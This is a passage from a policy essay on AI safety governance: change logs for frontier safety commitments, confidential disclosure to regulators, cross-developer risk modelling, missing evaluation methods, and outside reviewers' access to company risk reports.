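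If companies published a log of changes to their safety commitments and the reasons for them, outsiders could more easily notice gradual decline and tell sensible revisions from lower standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some of the twelve companies it reviewed had weakened their commitments without clear justification. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. With a stated tolerance to compare against, outsiders could see any later weakening.

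But a developer that announces weaker safeguards also tells attackers which model to use, and could give rivals a reason to lower theirs. The information-sharing the Frontier Model Forum proposes could be private instead. A developer could give a regulator the details in confidence and tell the public only that it had lowered a safeguard, though even that would give attackers a hint.

Someone also has to add up the risks across developers. The method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* could be a starting point, because it estimates how much risk rises when every attacker in a scenario uses AI, whichever company's model they choose. The tools for other harms are less developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed US federal framework relies on measurements that don't yet exist.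 There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, a government body would develop these methods with the companies it was measuring.

Outside monitors also need access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. But even with full access to one company, a reviewer can't discover a flaw that appears only when two companies' models work together, or learn how many of a contractor's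 other clients had the same problem.
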